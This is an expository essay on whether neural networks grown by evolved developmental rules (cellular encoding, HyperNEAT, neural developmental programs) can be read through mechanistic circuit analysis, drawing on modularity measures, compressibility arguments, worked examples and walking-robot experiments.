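# Whether neural networks grown from compact rules can be read by circuit analysis

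## Grown networks and what circuit analysis looks for

Most artificial neural networks get their connection weights from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the network's error. A smaller number are produced by simulated evolution. In some of these, the genome holds a short rule that a computer runs to produce the wiring, instead of a list of connections. The question is whether people can still work out how such a network does its job by finding a few parts inside it and showing that they are responsible, or whether the wiring is too distributed for such parts to exist.

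Grown networks could plausibly be hard to read, because no person designed their wiring. Evolution keeps the networks that score best on a task, and the score normally doesn't measure legibility, so a tangled network that scores 95 displaces a tidy one that scores 94. They could also plausibly be easy to read, because a short rule can only specify a large network by reusing itself. Reuse produces repeated structure, which is usually easier to understand than structure without repetition.

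### Evolving a network, and evolving a rule for one

Neuroevolution uses evolutionary algorithms to design neural networks. The introduction to the field's textbook, *Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang and colleagues, 2025), gives a small example. The algorithm starts with 100 random sets of weights for a network and tests each on the task. It keeps the best 20 and replaces the other 80 with offspring of those 20. Crossover makes each offspring by picking weights at random from two or more parents, and mutation then changes a randomly chosen weight. The process repeats until some network is good enough. The algorithm needs only a score for each network, whereas gradient training needs an objective with usable derivatives, because the derivative for each weight determines how that weight changes.

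The genome in that example is a direct encoding, which lists every connection of the network separately. The best-known method that uses direct encoding is NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which evolves the topology along with the weights. Each of its genes specifies a single connection (*Bio-Inspired Palette Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates*, 2026). The textbook's chapter *Indirect encodings* explains the drawback with a four-legged robot. Each leg is controlled in much the same way, but a direct encoding cannot reuse the solution for one leg on the others, so evolution has to discover it four times. Researchers have mostly used NEAT for small networks, in some cases with up to a few thousand connections.

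An indirect encoding is a genome that is shorter than the network it specifies because one piece of information sets many connections. For the robot, the leg controller could be stored once and applied four times with slight changes of timing. *Generative NeuroEvolution for Deep Learning* (2013) describes this as representing a pattern of parameters without enumerating them. The standard example is HyperNEAT, which evolves a small network of functions such as sine and Gaussian, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). HyperNEAT uses the CPPN to set each connection weight from the positions of the two neurons involved.

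Developmental encodings are indirect encodings that build the network over time, by steps such as cell division or local rewriting. Cellular encoding, which Frédéric Gruau developed in the early 1990s, shows how small the genome can be. Construction starts from one cell wired to the input and the output. The genome is a tree of instructions, and every cell carries a pointer to its current place in the tree. One instruction divides a cell into two in sequence, another divides it into two side by side, others negate a connection or add one to a cell's threshold, and an end instruction stops that branch. In the example that *Indirect encodings* reproduces, eight steps turn the single cell into a network that computes XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Another instruction can be added that jumps back to the top of the tree, with a counter for the number of jumps. When the counter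 is *n*, the genome grows a network that computes the parity of *n* + 1 bits (whether the number of ones is odd), so almost nothing else in the genome has to change to grow a larger parity network.

The evolved generator is the growth rule, and the network it produces, which is what performs the task, is the grown network. In *MorphoNAS* (2025) the growth rule is a small set of parameters for chemical signals, cell fates and the reach of axons. Running one such rule on a 20 by 15 grid grew a network of 31 neurons and 87 connections. (The target in that run was a graph of those dimensions. The run shows that a small rule can hit a specified structure, and leaves open whether the structure is good for anything.)

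CPPNs complicate this, because a CPPN can be either the growth rule or the network under study. *HyperENTM* (2017) calls CPPNs an abstraction of biological development rather than of brains, but they are still networks. *Using Indirect Encoding of Multiple Brains to Produce Multimodal Behavior* (2016) describes how a program repeatedly feeds a CPPN coordinates across some space and collects the outputs. The CPPN is the network that does the task if those outputs are the brightness of pixels in a picture, but it is a growth rule if they are the connection weights of a second network.

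A CPPN that draws pictures does not grow another network, and its own genome usually lists its connections one at a time, because NEAT is the usual algorithm for evolving CPPNs. So if evolved picture-drawing CPPNs turn out to be unusually tidy inside, that is a fact about evolutionary search under a direct encoding, and it doesn't carry over to the wiring that a CPPN generates for another network. This distinction matters for much of the evidence, including the contrast between "fractured entangled" and "unified factored" representations (roughly, whether a network splits one concept into several interfering copies or holds it once), which comes from picture-drawing CPPNs.

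### What circuit analysis does

Circuit analysis is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. A circuit is a subgraph of the network that, according to the analyst, carries out one identifiable part of the computation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, add the formal requirement that the subgraph contain at least one path from input neurons to output neurons.

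The analyst first needs units for describing the network, usually called features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations whose activity both predicts a concept and causally matters to it. A feature can be a single neuron, but it is often a direction across many neurons, since individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things.

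Next comes the search for the subgraph that matters, and the basic tool for it is activation patching. Run the network on an input *x* and record some measure *M* of its performance. Run it again on the same input, but overwrite the activations of a chosen set of components *S* with the values they took on a different, corrupted input. The importance of *S* is the difference:

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]}))$$

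A large drop means that *S* was carrying something the task needs. The ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) algorithm applies the same test to single connections. It works backwards from the output, patching each connection in turn and deleting it if the effect falls below a threshold. The remaining connections form the candidate circuit.

Researchers then test the candidate circuit by intervention. It is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when every connection outside it carries activations from the corrupted run. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. That range describes networks the methods were made for, so a grown network whose best circuit explains 70% of the variance would be ordinary.

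One success of circuit analysis is its account of induction heads, a mechanism in language models. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. In a two-layer model, one component copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C carries information about the B before it. At the final B, a second component attends to that position and retrieves C. Ablation experiments support this account.

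An analyst can also start with a candidate algorithm and look for groups of neurons whose states track its variables. The analyst then swaps activations between inputs to see whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

Both routes assume, as Méloux and colleagues state explicitly, that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain the behaviour and that a sparse subset of the network executes that algorithm. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A network might use every connection to run a simple algorithm, or it might produce the behaviour with a small part of itself that follows no algorithm anyone can state. To support these assumptions, Méloux and colleagues cite pruning studies, in which researchers delete much of a network with little loss of performance, and related work on small trainable subnetworks. That evidence concerns gradient-trained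 networks, which tend to start out larger than they need to be. NEAT instead adds structure gradually by mutation, so a network it evolved may have much less spare structure to prune.

### Why "hand-built" is the wrong comparison

Grown networks should be compared with gradient-trained ones, which nobody built by hand either. Engineers chose the architecture of those networks (how many layers, of what kind, joined in what order), and gradient descent set the weights. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The argument that nobody drew the wiring therefore applies almost as strongly to a language model, and can't show on its own that grown networks are any harder to read.

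In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each component reads from a shared stream of activations and adds its output back to it. This helps the analyst, because attention heads and layers can serve as ready-made nodes in a circuit diagram. A grown network may have no such divisions. If it contains feedback loops, the analyst must also unroll it over time before using ACDC, which needs a graph without cycles. But many grown networks are tiny compared with transformers. Patching every connection in a network with 31 neurons and 87 connections takes very little computing.

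A network grown by HyperNEAT differs from a gradient-trained one in its encoding, in the search process that found it, and often in the selection pressure, meaning what the score rewarded. Any of these differences could be the reason its wiring is unreadable. Experiments can partly separate them. Comparing NEAT with HyperNEAT changes the encoding while keeping the search broadly the same. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012) varied the selection pressure instead, and networks evolved under a penalty for connections became more modular than networks selected for performance alone.

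### Four meanings of "distributed wiring"

The phrase "distributed wiring" runs together at least four properties, and a network can have some of them without the others.

Density, the simplest measure, is the share of possible connections that exist. The *MorphoNAS* network is sparse, with 87 of the 930 one-way connections possible between 31 distinct neurons, or about 9%.

Regularity is repetition or symmetry in the wiring, which allows a description shorter than a list of every connection. It includes repetition with variation, as in the fingers of a hand. Indirect encodings are meant to produce regularity, which is independent of density. For example, a network could connect every pair of neurons, with each weight depending only on the distance between the two. It would be as dense as possible, but a one-line formula would describe all its weights. Someone who knew that formula might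 still not know what the network computes.

Structural modularity is how far connections fall inside groups of neurons rather than between them, compared with chance. The usual measure is *Q*, from Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. Divide the neurons into groups and compute

$$Q = \sum_i \left(e_{ii} - a_i^2\right)$$

where *e*<sub>ii</sub> is the share of all edges that lie inside group *i*, and *a*<sub>i</sub> is the share of all edge ends that belong to group *i*. If edges ignored the grouping, both ends of an edge would land in group *i* with probability *a*<sub>i</sub>², so the formula subtracts what chance would deliver. Putting every neuron into one big group gives 1 − 1 = 0.

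For example, if a network has two equal groups, with every possible connection inside each group and a fraction *p* of the possible connections between them, each group holds 1/(2(1 + *p*)) of the edges and half of the edge ends, so *Q* = (1 − *p*)/(2(1 + *p*)). *Q* is 0.5 with no cross-connections, 0.41 with a tenth of them, and 0 with all of them. The maximum for *g* equal groups is 1 − 1/*g*, so a *Q* of 0.45 is close to the maximum for two groups but only half the maximum for ten.

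Newman and Girvan found that networks with real community structure typically have a *Q* between 0.3 and 0.7. Fortunato and Barthélemy point out in *Resolution limit in community detection* that random graphs can also score high through fluctuations, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score expected for a random graph of the same size. They also showed that maximising *Q* can miss small modules. In a ring of 30 tight clusters of five nodes each, joined by single links, the correct division scores 0.876, while a wrong one that merges neighbouring clusters into pairs scores 0.888. Modules are at risk of being missed if they have fewer than about √(*L*/2) internal links, where *L* is the number of links in the whole network. For a network with 87 connections, that threshold is between six and seven. A standard XOR network with two hidden neurons has six connections, so maximising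 *Q* may miss the modules worth finding in small evolved networks.

Newman and Girvan's modularity measure also suits neural networks poorly, because it was developed mainly for undirected, unweighted links. Versions for directed and weighted networks exist, but *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), which uses a weighted version, reports limitations that arise because neural networks differ from the networks such methods usually handle.

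Functional modularity, the degree to which separate sets of neurons carry out separate subtasks, is the property closest to what circuit analysis needs, and structural modularity predicts it poorly. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested the link on the two-group design above, with 25 neurons in each group. Each group received its own handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on whether the two digits had the same parity, so in principle each group could recognise its own digit and needed only one bit from the other. They measured specialisation by reading digit identity out of each group's activity, by silencing a group, and by checking how stable a group's activity was when only the other digit changed. Even at *Q* above 0.4 the groups specialised only weakly, and all three measures rose sharply only near the ceiling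 of 0.5. In an earlier version with 100 neurons per group, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, found that two of their three measures did not start to rise until *Q* passed 0.49, which leaves fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections.

These are toy networks trained by gradient descent, so the thresholds may well differ for evolved ones. The finding that specialisation also depends on things outside the wiring diagram is probably more general. Specialisation weakened when the two digits were statistically correlated, because knowing one digit then told a group a good deal about the other. Networks with the same *Q* can therefore have different amounts of functional separation, so reporting *Q* alone does not show that evolved networks have parts an analyst could study one at a time.

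## What theory says about wiring grown from a compact rule

Some properties of a grown network can be derived from how its growth rule builds it, without experiments. The rule's length limits which networks it can specify, and its operations make some of those networks much easier to specify than others. A network of four inputs wired to four outputs is small enough to work through by hand, so it can serve as an example for several encodings.

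### Grammars and cell division

In *Designing Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms with Graph Generation System* (1990), Kitano replaced the list of connections in the genome with a grammar, to get shorter genomes and more regular wiring. The grammar produces a connectivity matrix, a table in which a 1 at row *i* and column *j* means that neuron *i* connects to neuron *j*. Shemer describes the steps in *Artificial life Seminar 1998* (1998). A start symbol expands into a 2 × 2 block of symbols, and each of those expands into another 2 × 2 block, so the table doubles in width every round. Sixteen fixed symbols stand for the sixteen possible 2 × 2 blocks of 0s and 1s, and evolution changes only the rules between the start symbol and these sixteen. A 0 or 1 that appears before the last round expands into a block of the same digit, and any symbol left after the last round becomes 0.

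Take the part of the table that links four inputs (rows) to four outputs (columns), and suppose the rules are

$$S \to \begin{pmatrix} A & B \\ B & A \end{pmatrix}, \quad A \to \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B \to \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two rounds of rewriting give eight connections in two separate blocks, each joining two inputs to two outputs. If *B* expands into 1s instead, all sixteen connections appear. The grammar is the same length in both cases.

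The saving comes from using *A* twice, and it grows quickly with the size of the network. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) describes a modern relative of Kitano's scheme whose genome grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons. According to the pseudocode in *Lsys GNN encoding method*, a network of 1,024 neurons needs a genome of 196 entries, while its connectivity matrix has 1,048,576. Doubling the number of neurons adds 16 entries to the genome and quadruples the size of the matrix.

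Kitano's grammar specifies which connections a network has but not how strong they are. Each network went through ten rounds of gradient training before it was scored. The wiring therefore has a short description, but the weights may not have one.

Cellular encoding, the cell-division scheme that can grow parity networks of different sizes, operates directly on the network instead of on a table. Gruau and Quatramaran, in *Cellular Encoding for Interactive Evolutionary Robotics*, describe how cells take turns in a queue and how the links change when a cell divides. In a sequential division, the first child keeps the parent's incoming links, the second keeps the outgoing links, and a new link runs from the first child to the second. In a parallel division, both children keep all the parent's links but have no link to each other. A "full" division combines the two and links the children in both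 directions, and can produce groups in which every neuron connects to every other.

Gruau and Quatramaran added cloning, in which both children carry on to the same next instruction instead of separate branches of the instruction tree. Three cloned divisions turn one cell into eight. The wiring then depends on the order of the divisions (leaving out the links to the network's external input and output):

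| Order of divisions | Resulting wiring | Connections | *Q* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential, parallel, parallel | Four inputs, each linked to all four outputs | 16 | 0 |
| Parallel, sequential, parallel | Two separate blocks of two inputs and two outputs | 8 | 0.5 |
| Parallel, parallel, sequential | Four separate pairs | 4 | 0.75 |

All three programs have the same length and produce perfectly regular wiring, but the wiring's modularity ranges from zero to the maximum for four groups. So reusing instructions guarantees that parts repeat, but not that they are separate.

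The older literature sometimes uses "modular" in a sense that doesn't imply high *Q*. Gruau's (1994) doctoral thesis presented cellular encoding as a tool for generating modular networks, by which it meant networks made of sub-networks arranged in a hierarchy, for example one sub-network repeated. Repeated sub-networks can be densely connected to each other, in which case *Q* is low.

Cellular encoding doesn't rule out irregular wiring either. *Indirect encodings* notes that it can represent any network topology, though good ones may be hard to evolve. An irregular network needs a long program. Without cloning or jumps back up the tree, the program can grow as fast as the network, in which case cellular encoding is effectively a direct encoding. Gruau and Quatramaran give an example grammar in which network size is proportional to genome size.

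Gruau and Quatramaran wanted controllers they could analyse by looking at the architecture, rather than a "densely connected neural soup". They achieved this partly by restricting the grammar themselves. Because their robot had eight legs, they forced three cloning divisions at the start of every program, which gave every controller eightfold symmetry. In earlier work on six-legged walking, evolution had found the repetition without being given the number of legs, but this took more than a million evaluations. The symmetry of the eight-legged controllers is therefore better evidence of what people can impose through an encoding than of what evolution does with one.

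### Wiring from coordinates

HyperNEAT skips the growth process and computes the finished wiring in one step. Gauci and Stanley (2007), in *Generating Large-Scale Neural Networks Through Discovering Geometric Regularities*, start by giving every neuron a position, for example on a 5 × 5 grid centred on the origin. For each ordered pair of neurons, the program feeds both positions into the CPPN and takes the output as the weight of the connection:

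$$w = \mathrm{CPPN}(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)$$

On that grid this takes 625 queries, including one for each neuron's connection to itself. The program drops any weight whose magnitude falls below a fixed threshold and rescales the rest. It then runs the network on the task and assigns the network's score to the CPPN. NEAT uses those scores to breed the next generation of CPPNs.

The regularity comes from the functions inside the CPPN. A Gaussian takes the same value at equal distances on either side of its peak, so it produces mirror symmetry, and a sine produces repetition. Combining a sine with a plain coordinate gives repetition with variation, because the coordinate keeps changing while the sine cycles. The CPPN has an output for every pair of points, so the same rule can wire networks of different sizes. Gauci and Stanley queried one CPPN on a 5 × 5 grid and then on a 7 × 7 grid and got the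 same pattern at a finer resolution. In a simple visual task, their solution still worked when scaled to a network of more than eight million connections.

Later variants change what the CPPN controls. *Bio-Inspired Palette Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* describes one that automatically places neurons where the CPPN's output varies most. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026), the CPPN also receives the simulated animal's age, so a single rule specifies a different wiring diagram for each age. A second output in that version, the link expression output, determines whether a connection exists, separately from its strength.

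In the original HyperNEAT, a single threshold determines which connections exist. Verbancsics and Stanley (2011), in *Constraining Connectivity to Encourage Modularity in HyperNEAT*, explain why this is a poor way to get modules. The threshold is the same for every pair of neurons, so raising it removes weak connections everywhere, whereas a modular network probably needs many connections in some places and few in others. The CPPN can still produce modules, but only by making weights small in exactly the right places, because whether a connection exists can't vary independently of its strength.

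### A small network inside every cell

Neural developmental programs return to growth over time. Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023), in *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, put a copy of the same small neural networks in every neuron of the network under construction. Each neuron has a state, which is a list of numbers. Growth starts from a single neuron, or from inputs wired straight to outputs, and runs in cycles:

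1. Neurons pass their states along their connections, and one small network updates each state from what arrives. The number of message-passing steps equals the diameter of the network, so information can cross it.
2. Another small network reads each neuron's state and decides whether that neuron should divide. A new neuron connects to its parent and to the parent's immediate neighbours, and takes the average of its parents' states.
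3. A third small network reads the states of each pair of neurons and sets the weight between them. The program can then prune the weakest connections.

The last step closely resembles HyperNEAT, which also uses one function to compute each connection's weight from descriptions of the two neurons it joins. In HyperNEAT these descriptions are positions that the experimenter chose, whereas here they are states that emerged during growth. This makes the rule harder to inspect, because an analyst can plot HyperNEAT's weights against the layout of the neurons, but the numbers in a grown state have no agreed meaning.

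Because the rule is shared, two neurons with identical states also receive identical weights from every other neuron. Averaging the parents' states makes neurons more alike, and too much uniformity would leave a network of duplicates. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) cites work by Nisioti and colleagues, who found that growth had to keep neurons diverse to produce working controllers. They maintained this diversity with internal hidden states and inhibition between neighbouring cells.

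Najarro and colleagues grew small networks. A program with 14 parameters grew a four-neuron network that computes XOR. One with 162 parameters grew a network of 10 neurons and 33 connections that balances a pole on a cart. Another with 868 parameters grew a network of 16 neurons and 78 connections that often landed a simulated spacecraft but scored too low to count as solving the task. In all three cases the program has more parameters than the network has weights, and Najarro and colleagues acknowledge that this was often so. These programs are growth rules, but they aren't compact. The number of parameters stays fixed as the network grows, so compression would come only with larger networks.

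An earlier method from the same group did compress. *HyperNCA* (Najarro, Sudhakaran and colleagues, 2022) used a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same small neural network, with input only from neighbouring cells. After a fixed number of updates, the values in the grid become the weights of a controller. A rule with 314 parameters grew 1,792 weights for a four-legged walking robot, and another with 548 parameters grew 22,960.

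### What a short rule guarantees

Suppose a growth rule is *k* bits long and the procedure that runs it is fixed. There are 2<sup>*k*</sup> strings of *k* bits, and each produces one network, so rules of that length can produce at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> networks. By comparison, the 930 possible connections among 31 neurons allow 2<sup>930</sup> wiring diagrams, even ignoring weights. Rules of 200 bits can produce at most one in 2<sup>730</sup> of them.

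A grown network is compressible whenever its rule is shorter than its list of connections, because the rule and the program that runs it together give a shorter description of the wiring. The network's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints its wiring, is therefore low.

*Kolmogorov Random Graphs and the Incompressibility Method*, by Buhrman, Li and colleagues, shows that few graphs have a compact description. The paper writes a graph of *n* nodes as a string of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 bits, one for each possible undirected edge. At most one graph in 2<sup>*c*</sup> can be shortened by more than *c* bits, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten. Almost all graphs are therefore close to incompressible, and these graphs look alike. Each node connects to about half of the others, and every pair of nodes has about *n*/4 separate two-step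 paths between them, which is close to the worst case for someone looking for parts. The counting argument shows that networks grown from a compact rule can't be random draws from all possible wiring diagrams, because nearly all such draws would be close to incompressible.

The argument covers only what the rule specifies, so it doesn't apply to the weights of Kitano's networks, which came from training. It also gives no guarantee for the neural developmental programs that were larger than their networks. Any random numbers used during growth count as part of the description. HyperNCA usually starts from a grid of random values, at least one for each weight in the finished controller. If those values were truly random, the 314 parameters would not be a complete description of the network. In practice a computer generates them from a short program and a seed, so the full description is still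 short. But this means a very short description can produce numbers that nobody could tell from noise by looking at them.

### Short rules with random-looking output

Wiring can look random in the same way. In a Paley graph of 29 neurons, numbered 0 to 28, two neurons are connected if the difference between their numbers leaves the same remainder as a perfect square when divided by 29. Each neuron connects to exactly 14 of the other 28, and every pair has six or seven two-step paths between them. These figures almost exactly match those that Buhrman and colleagues derive for incompressible graphs, even though the rule fits in one sentence. No division of the network into groups can give a *Q* above 0.16, because the connections are spread too evenly.

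A Paley graph is also extremely regular, since shifting every neuron's number by one leaves the wiring unchanged. This is easy to see from the rule, but probably not from a wiring diagram with the neurons in scrambled order. No general procedure exists for finding the shortest description of an object, so an analyst can't count on recovering a short rule from the wiring alone. With a grown network, the experimenter at least has the growth rule, although the rule evolution found may not be the shortest or easy to understand.

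A related worry is computational irreducibility, which *HyperNCA* (Najarro et al.) discusses. For some short deterministic rules, the only way to learn the state after *n* steps is to run all *n* steps. If growth works like this, nobody can predict the wiring from the rule without growing the network. This is a serious obstacle to reading the rule instead of the network, but only a weak argument that the network itself is unreadable. Growing a network with a few thousand weights takes little compute, and circuit analysis starts from the finished network anyway.

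So compressibility is not enough for readability. It isn't strictly necessary either, because an analyst may need only the few connections that matter for one behaviour, however irregular the rest are.

### Two rules for the same eight neurons

A legible network can also look distributed when an analyst inspects it one connection at a time. For example, suppose the four inputs sit at positions −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on a line, and the four outputs sit at the same positions on a second line. Here *x*<sub>1</sub> is the position of an input and *x*<sub>2</sub> is the position of an output.

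Rule A keeps a connection, with weight 1, only where *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> is positive. An input on the left then connects only to outputs on the left, and likewise on the right. The resulting eight connections form two separate blocks, so *Q* is 0.5, the maximum for two groups.

Rule B keeps every connection and sets its weight to *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>:

| Output position | Input at −1.5 | Input at −0.5 | Input at 0.5 | Input at 1.5 |
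| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −2.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | −2.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

All sixteen connections exist, and no division into groups does better than *Q* = 0, even when the calculation includes the sizes of the weights. By any measure of separation, rule A gives the more readable network.

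Now work out what the outputs of rule B receive. If the activities of the inputs are *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>4</sub>, from left to right, the output at position *x*<sub>2</sub> receives

$$x_2 \left(-1.5a_1 - 0.5a_2 + 0.5a_3 + 1.5a_4\right) = x_2 s$$

The sum *s* measures how far the activity leans to the right. It is the same for every output, and each output receives *s* multiplied by its own position. The weight matrix therefore has rank one, which means that every row is a multiple of a single row, and the sixteen connections carry only one number. Under rule A, the left outputs receive *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> and the right outputs receive *a*<sub>3</sub> + *a*<sub>4</sub>, so the matrix has rank two. The dense network is simpler than the rule A network when we count the quantities carried instead of the connections.

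Whether an analyst finds this depends on the basis, which is the set of units used to describe the activity. Rule B looks thoroughly distributed in the basis of single neurons, because every input affects every output, but it has one part in a basis that includes the direction *s*. Circuit analysis allows features that are directions across many neurons, so it can read rule B if the analyst looks for directions.

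Deleting connections one at a time would give a worse answer. The four corner weights, at ±2.25, account for 81% of the variance in the outputs if the inputs are independent and have equal variance. A method that removes weak connections could therefore return those four as the circuit. That circuit would be fairly accurate by the usual standards, but it would omit the middle inputs and miss the fact that the network computes a single sum. HyperNEAT's threshold has a similar effect. A threshold of 0.5 removes the four weakest connections and raises the matrix from rank one to rank two, so the simplest description of the network gets longer even though the network is sparser.

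The example is deliberately easy. It has one layer, and anyone who knows the rule can see that its formula is a product of one part that depends on the input and another that depends on the output. Whenever a CPPN's formula is a sum of *r* such products, the matrix has rank at most *r*. For instance, sin(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>) equals sin *x*<sub>2</sub> cos *x*<sub>1</sub> − cos *x*<sub>2</sub> sin *x*<sub>1</sub>, so a network wired by that formula passes on at most two quantities, even with a thousand neurons on each side. Many formulas don't split up like this. Even if every layer has low rank, the overall computation may still be hard to understand in a network with several layers and nonlinear neurons.

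### How geometry can favour local wiring

Replacing the sine with a Gaussian gives a very different network. Verbancsics and Stanley work through a small case with three source neurons at positions −1, 0 and 1 and one target at 0. If the weight is a Gaussian of the difference in position, the three weights are

$$e^{-1} \approx 0.37, \quad e^{0} = 1, \quad e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

Connections are strongest between neurons at the same position and weaken equally on both sides. A single node in the CPPN is enough to bias the whole network toward short connections. Modules often consist of neurons that lie close together, so this is a simple step toward modularity.

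Locality is only a step toward modularity, as the eight neurons show. Neighbouring positions are 1 apart, so the Gaussian gives weights of 1, 0.37, 0.02 and 0.0001 at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3. The threshold determines which connections survive. At 0.5, only the four straight connections survive, and the division into left and right halves has a *Q* of 0.5. At 0.2, ten connections survive, two of them crossing the middle, and *Q* falls to 0.3. At 0.01, fourteen survive and *Q* is 0.07. Locality alone also doesn't determine where the boundaries between modules should go. In a long row of neurons, the surviving connections form a continuous band. Cutting the band into segments gives a high *Q*, although no cut is more natural than another. Verbancsics and Stanley add that some connections should not be local, and they treat locality as a starting bias that evolution can adjust.

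With no threshold, the Gaussian network is as dense as rule B and its formula is about as short, but its matrix has full rank. Looking for a few shared quantities, which worked well for rule B, is the wrong approach here because the best single sum captures only 54% of the squared weights. Every output applies the same template, centred on its own position, so an analyst who understands one output understands them all, apart from effects at the edges. Two similarly short rules can therefore produce equally dense networks that need different methods of analysis.

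### What evolution is likely to find

All this concerns what a short rule can produce. Evolution samples rules by mutation, so it matters which networks come up often. A body of theory on "simplicity bias" addresses this. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that a random genome produces the network *x*, and *K̃*(*x*) is an estimate of the length of the network's shortest description, the theory sets a ceiling:

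$$P(x) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(x) - b}$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the encoding. If *a* is 1, each extra bit in an output's description halves the upper bound on its probability. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) summarizes the result: outputs with high probability will be simple, and complex outputs will be rare. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) lists conditions for the effect: there should be many possible outputs, far more inputs than outputs, and a simple procedure that turns inputs into outputs.

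Growth rules plausibly meet these conditions for the pattern of connections, because many CPPNs give the same pattern after thresholding. It is less clear that they do for exact weights, since almost any change to a CPPN alters the weights slightly. When a neural developmental program is larger than the network it grows, the counting argument gives no guarantee. But many programs then produce each network, as simplicity bias requires, so these programs could still tend to grow regular wiring without compression.

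Most of the evidence comes from outside neural networks. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, argue that biological variation arises with a strong bias toward forms that have simple descriptions. For example, random mutation produces symmetric protein complexes more often than asymmetric ones because their bonding patterns take less information to specify. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports simplicity bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures drawn by a simple model of development. Biomorphs are the closer analogy to grown networks, but they don't compute anything. Selection for a difficult task could favour complex wiring even if mutation rarely produces it.

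The ceiling also doesn't distinguish readable networks from unreadable ones. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* warns that some high-probability outputs look complex although they are simple. Many simple networks also have no modules. Connecting every input to every output takes no longer to describe than dividing them into two blocks, and arguably less time, because there is no boundary to specify.

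Theory therefore gives good reason to expect regular wiring when the growth rule is short and reuses its parts. It gives no general reason to expect modules. Whether they form depends on whether the encoding can easily switch off connections in the right places and whether the task rewards doing so. Legibility depends on the rule and the units the analyst chooses, and a low *Q* or a dense wiring diagram isn't enough to determine whether a network is legible.

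## Evolution experiments on whether grown networks are modular

Researchers who use developmental encodings often expect them to produce modular networks. *Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control* (2024) lists modularity and regularity among the reported benefits of such encodings, as patterns that emerge naturally from growth, and cites the standard 2009 article on HyperNEAT. The evidence for regularity is good, but HyperNEAT has a poor record on modularity, at least without help from the experimenter. Directly encoded networks rarely become modular on their own either, so the compact growth rule can't be the only cause.

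### Regular wiring in walking robots

The best evidence for regularity comes from a simulated four-legged robot. In *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks with Generative Encodings Inspired by Developmental Biology*, Clune (2010) evolved controllers for the robot with HyperNEAT and two direct encodings, running 50 trials of each. One direct encoding was ordinary NEAT. The other was FT-NEAT, a fixed-topology version whose networks had the same neurons and possible connections as HyperNEAT's, so it differed from HyperNEAT in little besides the encoding.

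These networks had three layers of 20 neurons, with each layer laid out in four rows of five. Every neuron could connect to every neuron in the next layer, which allowed 800 connections. Each row of inputs carried the joint angles and ground contact of one leg, plus one general signal such as the tilt of the body or a sine wave for keeping time. Each row of outputs set the three joints of one leg. The score depended only on how far the robot travelled.

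All 50 of the best HyperNEAT robots had regular gaits. Most either bounded with all four legs in unison or moved three legs together and the front right leg in opposite phase, a bit like a gallop. Only a few of the directly encoded robots moved regularly, and the rest mostly flailed, tripped and fell over. Robots from both direct encodings also covered less ground on average than the HyperNEAT robots.

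HyperNEAT's wiring was regular too. Clune found left-right, top-bottom and diagonal symmetries, and motifs that repeated from neuron to neuron while gradually changing. Some networks made an exception for one row, one column or a single neuron. The FT-NEAT networks looked like random weights. This was true even of the best FT-NEAT robot, whose gait was fairly regular, so regular behaviour doesn't require regular wiring. (Clune didn't compare the wiring of the NEAT networks, because their hidden layers varied in number.)

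To measure the difference, Clune wrote each network's weights to a text file and compressed it with gzip. Compression saved an average of 4,488 bytes for HyperNEAT and 3,349 for FT-NEAT. Random numbers stored as text also shrink when compressed, so the gap between the two figures matters more than either figure alone. The gap probably understates how regular HyperNEAT's networks were, because gzip detects repeated symbols but misses patterns such as weights that rise in equal steps.

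The regularity seems to come from the encoding more than from selection. In the first generation, before any selection, some random CPPNs already coordinated the robot's legs, and Clune saw nothing similar among the random FT-NEAT and NEAT networks. The output layer gives better evidence. The robot did not use the last two columns of outputs, which held eight of the 20 output neurons, so the connections to those neurons could not affect fitness. HyperNEAT's patterns still nearly always continued across them.

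Up to 160 of the 800 possible connections can belong to a tidy pattern without having any function. Someone reading the network from a picture of its wiring could easily assign them a role, but deleting them would show that they have none.

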